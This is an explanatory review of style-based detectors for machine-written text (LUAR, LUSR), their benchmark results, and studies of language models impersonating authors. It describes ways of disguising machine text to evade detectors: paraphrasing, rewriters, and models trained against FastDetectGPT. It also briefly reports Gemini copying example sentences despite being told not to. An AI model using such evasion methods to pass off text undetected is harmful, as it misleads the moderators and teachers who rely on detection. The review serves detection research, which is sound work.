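Another version of the paper gives higher figures for the Reddit-only LUAR, 0.905 and 0.981, which would put it at the top of the table. The lower figures look more reliable because they are much closer to the averages of the paper's separate results for the five collections, 0.875 and 0.952. For the other detectors in the table, such averages are within about 0.013 of the overall score.

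All three versions of LUAR do far better than SBERT, so LUAR isn't just matching texts by meaning. They also beat LogRank, the best of the zero-shot detectors, which need no examples of the target model's writing. More text helps LUAR a lot but LogRank very little.

LUAR's lead over Prototypical Networks is small. Prototypical Networks is a general method for learning from few examples. It averages the examples' vectors into a prototype and assigns a new item to the nearest prototype. Rivera Soto and colleagues built theirs on RoBERTa and trained it on the political posts by people and older language models. The best version of LUAR scores 0.015 higher with five documents and 0.020 higher with ten, and catches about 3 and 4 percentage points more of the machine text, respectively. The Reddit-only LUAR is nearly level with Prototypical Networks at five documents and slightly ahead at ten.

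Still, the Reddit-only LUAR has 40 million fewer parameters than Prototypical Networks and, unlike it, was not trained to detect machine-written text. It is surprising that a model trained only to tell Reddit users apart can match a purpose-built detector, and this is better evidence for the paper's main idea than LUAR's narrow lead.

### Some kinds of text are much harder

The results behind these averages differ widely between collections. The table shows pAUC with five documents for the Reddit-only LUAR and for Prototypical Networks. "One model" is the test described above. In the "any of several" test, the detector had a support sample from every model in the collection and had to detect text by any of them.

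| Collection | LUAR, one model | Prototypical Networks, one model | LUAR, any of several | Prototypical Networks, any of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.894 | 0.951 | 0.804 | 0.731 |
| Peer reviews | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.851 | 0.498 |
| WikiHow | 0.861 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.499 |
| Wikipedia | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.640 | 0.504 |

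LUAR's detection is essentially perfect on Amazon reviews, even though the language models were imitating individual reviewers. On Wikipedia, it catches only about 41% of the text by a single model, possibly because Wikipedia's human authors follow a house style, which makes a model's writing harder to distinguish from theirs. With ten documents, the Wikipedia score rises to 0.867, which corresponds to catching about 74%.

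These tests also use fairly few human documents. M4 has about 3,000 each for Wikipedia, WikiHow and scientific abstracts, which makes at most 300 episodes of ten documents per source. A false-alarm rate of 1% then means three misclassified episodes, so the score depends heavily on the few human episodes that look most like machine text.

LUAR's advantage is much larger when the task is to detect any of several models. Prototypical Networks do no better than chance on three of the five collections. This is odd, because they scored 0.885 on peer reviews when there was only one target model, and Rivera Soto and colleagues don't explain it. They also leave the scoring rule unclear, so it is hard to know whether the method fails here or the rule suits it badly.

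The paper states that the LUAR trained on older models' output does best in this test, mainly because of the peer reviews. But in the results by collection, it scores 0.820 on peer reviews with five documents, below the Reddit-only LUAR's 0.851. Averaged over all five collections, the two are level with five documents, and the Reddit-only LUAR leads with ten, 0.939 to 0.913. Another version of the paper puts the machine-trained LUAR far ahead on peer reviews, so the statement may be left over from older results. On the figures above, training on machine text doesn't help much.

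### Judging a single document

A moderator can often collect ten posts from a suspicious account, but many people who want a detector have only one document. In the appendix, Rivera Soto and colleagues tested a hard version of the single-document case. The support sample was one machine-written document picked at random from the output of all the models, and the detector had to judge one new document, possibly by a different model.

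With one document on each side, LUAR scored 0.682, which corresponds to catching about 37% of the machine-written text. With two on each side, it scored 0.759, or about 52%. CISR did slightly better, at 0.707 and 0.779. An OpenAI detector that the researchers had retrained on older models' output scored 0.660 on single documents without a support sample, so LUAR's advantage nearly disappears when there is so little text.

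CISR also did better in this kind of test with longer samples. The researchers note that mixed support samples put LUAR at a disadvantage because every episode in its training had a single author.

### Paraphrasing and watermarks

Someone who wants to avoid detection can run the text through a paraphraser. Rivera Soto and colleagues simulated this with DIPPER, a paraphrasing language model, set to a lexical diversity of 20%. They paraphrased a growing share of the machine-written episodes of five documents each. Both LUAR and Prototypical Networks got worse at detection as the share grew.

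They responded by paraphrasing the support sample too, so that the detector could compare new text with both the original sample and its paraphrase. This reduced the drop in LUAR's score. That result makes sense if the paraphraser is a language model with its own style, because the detector can then treat it as another author. But in this experiment the defender used the same paraphraser as the attacker. A real defender would have to guess which one the attacker used, or collect examples of its output. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) returned to the problem of disguised text a year later.

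The appendix also compares LUAR with watermarking. The watermarking scheme tested splits the language model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model favours green words as it writes. A detector that knows which words are green can check whether a text has suspiciously many of them. The researchers watermarked Amazon reviews generated by Llama-2 and found that LUAR did as well as the watermark detector, or better, once it had at least 48 tokens. LUAR held up considerably better than the watermark detector when the reviews were paraphrased with DIPPER.

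Amazon reviews are LUAR's easiest collection, so this comparison favours LUAR. But LUAR also needs no cooperation from whoever runs the language model, which is a practical advantage because anyone can run an open model without a watermark.

### What the detector needs

All the experiments were in English. The only obstacle Rivera Soto and colleagues see to training on other languages is the need for a lot of text with known authors, which is harder to find in languages that people use less online.

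A more basic limit is that style-based detectors need examples of machine-written text. In 2024 the researchers argued that only a handful of companies could train powerful models, so defenders could collect samples from each model in advance. They expected this to get harder as the number of models grew. Defenders would then have to wait for cases of abuse and use those texts as examples, so the first texts from an unfamiliar model could go undetected. In their 2026 paper on LUSR, Rivera Soto and colleagues describe this as a weakness of current style-based detectors, because examples of the same kind of text "may not always be available".

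## How has style-based detection held up against newer models and attempts to disguise text?

Style-based detection has held up well against most kinds of disguise, as long as the detector has several documents to analyze. With only one document, LUAR misses most machine-written text. There is less evidence on newer models, because many tests still use text that language models wrote in 2023 or earlier.

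### LUAR with one document and with five

In their 2026 paper on LUSR, Rivera Soto and colleagues repeated the few-shot test on the M4 texts and Amazon reviews from 2024. They multiplied pAUC by 100, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Detector | 1 support document | 5 support documents |
|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 69 | 96 |
| LUAR with Twitter and StackExchange | 60 | 89 |
| LUAR with older models' output | 61 | 88 |
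| LUAR, Reddit only | 60 | 87 |
| CISR | 58 | 84 |
| SBERT | 52 | 62 |

With a single example, LUAR scores 60, which corresponds to catching about 20% of the machine-written text, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 1%. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models, scores higher without any examples, at 69, or about 38%.

The five-document scores are harder to compare with Binoculars. For all the older few-shot detectors, they match the 2024 results after rounding, so the researchers seem to have kept the earlier set-up, in which the text being tested also came in groups of five. The zero-shot detectors probably judged one document at a time, since LogRank scored 76 on groups of five in 2024 but only 50 in the new comparison. The one-document scores are safer to compare with Binoculars, and on those LUSR only matches it.

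LUSR's lead over LUAR doesn't have this problem. It also holds when the detector must detect text from any of several models: LUSR scores 93 with five documents, and the best LUAR scores 83. For this test, the detector averages the vectors of each model's support documents and takes the text's highest similarity to any of these averages. This rule is clearer than the "minimum score" in the 2024 paper.

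### Learning style by undoing a paraphrase

LUSR developed from a defence against paraphrasing. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024) trained a language model to reconstruct an approximation of the original text from a paraphrase. Their system first checks whether a text looks like a machine paraphrase. If it does, the model generates 100 possible originals, and the system keeps the one whose LUAR vector is furthest from that of the paraphrase. The system then runs an ordinary detector on the restored text.

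The researchers tested this on Reddit comments, scientific abstracts and film reviews. Each test set had 500 human texts, 500 paraphrases of human texts and 500 paraphrases of machine texts, and the paraphrased human texts counted as human. They report an average relative improvement of 22% across seven detectors. The average AUC rose from about 70 to about 82 out of 100. A detector that had started out worse than chance made some of the largest gains, but Binoculars improved too, from 77 to 89 on Reddit. The defence also worked across subjects. When Rivera Soto and colleagues trained it on film reviews and tested it on scientific abstracts, or the reverse, no detector's score fell.

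For LUSR, the group turned the same task into a way of learning style. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text and changes the way it is written, so whatever someone would need to know to undo the paraphrase, apart from the meaning, should be style. Training takes four steps:

1. A language model, Mistral-7B, paraphrases a human-written Reddit post.
2. SBERT turns the original post into a vector that represents its meaning.
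3. LUSR turns the original post into a second vector.
4. Another language model receives both vectors and the paraphrase, and tries to reproduce the original word for word.

The loss is

loss = −Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; paraphrase, meaning vector, style vector)

where tᵢ is the i-th token of the original. Suppose the post reads "cant believe they cancelled it lol" and the paraphrase is "It is surprising that the programme was cancelled." The paraphrase and the meaning vector already convey the cancellation. The LUSR vector helps most if it conveys that the writer drops apostrophes and capitals and adds "lol".

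The researchers froze SBERT and trained the other parts, so LUSR gains little by duplicating the meaning that SBERT already supplies. When they trained SBERT as well, LUSR's five-document score fell from 96 to 91.

LUAR's training requires knowing which posts share an author. LUSR's loss doesn't use authorship, although the researchers did use author identities to choose a varied set of posts from 63,184 people. LUSR is slightly worse than LUAR at authorship verification, but it scores 25 on STEL-or-Content, compared with 5 for LUAR.

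A simpler explanation for LUSR's success at detection may be that every training pair contrasts a person's wording with a machine's, which trains the network directly on the distinction detectors need. It doesn't seem to have learned only Mistral's style, since training on paraphrases by two other models gave five-document scores of 96 and 93. But all three paraphrasers are fairly small open models. Rivera Soto and colleagues also acknowledge that LUSR treats anything SBERT fails to capture as style, even if it is part of the meaning.

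### Detection without examples

LUSR also has a zero-shot version. It relies on the idea that people write in more varied ways than language models do, so machine-written texts should lie close together. The researchers chose a central point c and trained the network to move machine text towards it:

loss = (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ) − c|²

Here xᵢ is one of N machine-written training texts and f(xᵢ) is its vector. A second, contrastive term separates human texts from machine texts. The detector then measures how far a new text lies from c and classifies distant texts as human-written.

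This detector doesn't need examples from the model under suspicion, but its training used plenty of labelled machine text. The researchers trained it on MAGE, a collection of text by people and 27 language models, and then tested it on another part of MAGE. These are the pAUC scores:

| Detector | MAGE |
|---|---|
| Longformer, a supervised classifier | 81 |
| LUSR, zero-shot version | 78 |
| Nearest neighbours on LUSR vectors | 73 |
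| Nearest neighbours on LUAR vectors | 65 |
| FastDetectGPT | 63 |
| Binoculars | 54 |

The nearest-neighbour detectors classify a text using the labels of the training texts whose vectors are most similar to its own. FastDetectGPT and Binoculars rely on word probabilities and were not trained on MAGE, so LUSR's lead over them partly reflects its access to similar text.

The comparison with Longformer is fairer because both detectors used the same training data. LUSR seems better at detecting text from language models missing from that data, with an AUC of 97 to Longformer's 93, but worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, where its AUC was 91 to Longformer's 95. These ordinary AUCs don't show how either detector performs when false alarms must stay below 1%.

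Longformer scored 81 on MAGE but only 58 on the M4 data, so its MAGE score also overstates how well it works elsewhere. The M4 comparison doesn't include LUSR's zero-shot version, so it can't show whether that version would have transferred any better.

Style vectors did less well in a broader benchmark. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets in seven languages. LUAR finished near the top of the overall English ranking, practically level with STAR, another model trained to recognise authors. But DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model, was best at distinguishing AI text, scoring 36, against 28 and 25 for two versions of LUAR. On text altered to avoid detection, DeBERTa and STAR both scored 100, while the two LUAR versions scored 75 and 73.

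Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's success to its original training, which included spotting words that another language model had substituted. The detection scores appear to come mostly from clustering, in which a program groups texts without labelled examples. These scores don't contradict the few-shot results, but they show that a model doesn't have to be trained on authorship to produce vectors that separate human text from machine text.

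The STEB paper's tables don't include LUSR. The developers' Hugging Face page for LUSR, in an update dated 08/06/2026, lists it first in one of STEB's two overall rankings and third in the other. Rivera Soto is the first author of both the LUSR and STEB papers, so this isn't an independent test.

### Text in disguise

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 and partly funded through HIATUS, tested whether disguising machine text removes its style. The researchers applied seven kinds of disguise to Reddit comments by language models. Some rewrote finished text, and others changed how the model produced it. The average AUCs were:

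| Detector | Average AUC on disguised text |
|---|---|
| Style-based few-shot detector | 95 |
| Meaning-based few-shot detector | 73 |
| Binoculars | 70 |
| FastDetectGPT | 66 |

The researchers gave the style detector 100 examples from the original, undisguised model, a large advantage over the zero-shot detectors. A moderator who doesn't know which model produced a suspicious post wouldn't have such examples. But the meaning-based detector had the same 100 examples and still scored 22 points lower, so the examples alone can't explain the result. The researchers also report that the style detector held up when its examples came from other language models.

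The zero-shot detectors scored only between 65 and 79 on undisguised text, so their low averages don't mean that disguise ruined them. The clearest damage came when the researchers trained language models specifically to evade FastDetectGPT. That detector's AUC fell from 65 to 35, while the style detector scored 96. The style detector's lowest score was 87, on a disguise that made the text easier for both zero-shot detectors to catch. Using both kinds of detector together might therefore be safer than relying on either alone.

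Style is not a complete defence, however. A purpose-built rewriter defeated every detector in the study when there was only one document to judge.

### Judging a source instead of a document

Detection recovered as the number of documents grew. To judge several documents from one source, the researchers averaged the detector's scores. Much of the random variation between documents then cancels out, while any consistent difference between human and machine writing remains. If machine documents score δ higher on average, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, then averaging N independent documents gives

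separation = √N × δ/σ

If δ is one-fifth of σ and the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUC is about 56 for one document, barely better than chance, and about 84 for 50 documents.

Five documents were enough for the detectors to identify rewritten text from blogs, but rewritten text from Reddit remained hard to detect with as many as 50. The researchers attribute the difference to the rewriter's training on informal Reddit comments, which are less structured than blogs.

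The researchers conclude that reliable detection should judge a source, such as a student or an account, by many writing samples. They consider this especially important in universities, where a false accusation can do serious harm. One objection is that the person under suspicion decides what to submit, so the samples may not exist. The researchers reply that schools often keep a student's earlier essays, conference organisers can pool a reviewer's reports, and social media platforms hold posting histories. They don't claim that such samples are always available.

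Averaging across many documents works for an established account, but not for a new one or an anonymous letter. It also works best if the source used a language model for everything. If a student wrote half of her essays herself, the average difference would halve, and the detector would need about four times as many essays to reach the same separation. Essays from before she started using a chatbot could therefore hide the change unless the teacher examined the recent ones separately.

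### Can language models imitate individuals?

Three studies from 2026, all by researchers outside the LUAR group, suggest that chatbots seldom succeed when simply asked to write like a particular person. If they usually succeeded, detectors that rely on style would be easy to evade.

Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, had the language model Qwen 3 write blog posts in the style of 50 real bloggers. The model received a neutral summary of what each post should cover. Depending on the method, it also received samples of the blogger's writing, a description of the blogger's style, or samples together with contrasting ones by other people. Sawant then measured LUAR similarity between groups of five posts:

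| Comparison | Average LUAR similarity |
|---|---|
| Model's posts imitating different bloggers | 0.86 |
| Posts by the same blogger | 0.76 |
| Posts by two different bloggers | 0.63 |
| Personalised output and the target blogger | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Output without personalisation and the target blogger | 0.48 |

Personalisation made the output only slightly more like the target blogger's writing. By LUAR's measure, the imitations were less like the target's posts than a random other blogger's were, and much more like one another. They did vary somewhat by target, and LUAR could match generated posts that shared a target with an AUC of 92, so the model seems to have kept its own style and varied it slightly for each blogger.

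Some of the gap may come from the period rather than the author, since all the bloggers wrote between 1999 and 2004 and could resemble one another more than they resemble a recent language model. Sawant repeated the test with a second model, GLM-4, and ten bloggers. The similarities ranged from 0.42 to 0.58, still below the similarity between two different people.

In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, the forensic linguists Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets to imitate specific people, using four prompting methods of increasing complexity. They then used six verification methods, including LUAR and LambdaG (Nini also led the work on LambdaG), to test whether the target had written each result. The verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, and elaborate prompts worked no better overall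 than a one-sentence request.

LUAR rejected the imitations more reliably than it rejected genuine texts by other people. On emails from the energy company Enron, its rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for GPT-4o's imitations. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR must have correctly rejected at most about 59% of the genuine emails by other people, which makes it mediocre at telling employees apart.

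Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR may be detecting AI text, though it wasn't designed to. GPT-4o's imitations had a wider vocabulary and less repetition than the real authors' writing. The study is narrow, though, because all the imitations within each collection were rewrites of the same source text.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested newer models on a different task. Each model read three Amazon reviews by one person and wrote a new review about another kind of product. The researchers first compared six style models on genuine reviews and chose a version of LUAR, which had the highest AUC (96). They counted an imitation as successful if LUAR placed it close enough to the real reviews to pass as the same author's work.

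| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini succeeded largely by copying. Its reviews contained about 700 exact sentence matches with the examples under each type of prompt, even when the prompt prohibited copying. Comparing each person's own reviews with one another produced only 58. LUAR is therefore inadequate as the only measure of imitation, because a close match can reflect copied sentences as well as a reproduced style. Gupta and Ishihara recommend checking for copied text alongside any similarity score.

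The two impersonation studies complement each other. Zeng and Nini tested only one, older language model, but they confirmed the result with methods that work very differently from LUAR. Gupta and Ishihara relied on LUAR to score the imitations, but they tested six models from five companies. They also chose 100 reviewers with unusually consistent styles, who should be easier to imitate, and most of the models still failed to imitate them.

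Both studies tested simple prompts, and a more determined impersonator might do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite 2025 work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks on verification systems succeeded up to 78% of the time. A failed imitation could still fool a human reader, which neither study tested.

Gupta and Ishihara also trained classifiers to identify which of the six models, or a person, had written each review. With LUAR's vectors, the classifier was right 86.5% of the time and recognised more than 95% of the human reviews. With simple counts of words and word pairs, it did just as well, at 86.7%. The list of the most useful words includes "I've" and "don't" twice, probably because some texts use curly apostrophes and others straight ones, so some of that accuracy may come from typography.

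The six models were available by January 2026, and none of these studies tested LUAR, LUSR or any other detector on text from newer models. Gupta and Ishihara describe their results as a snapshot and call for regular retesting as new models appear.
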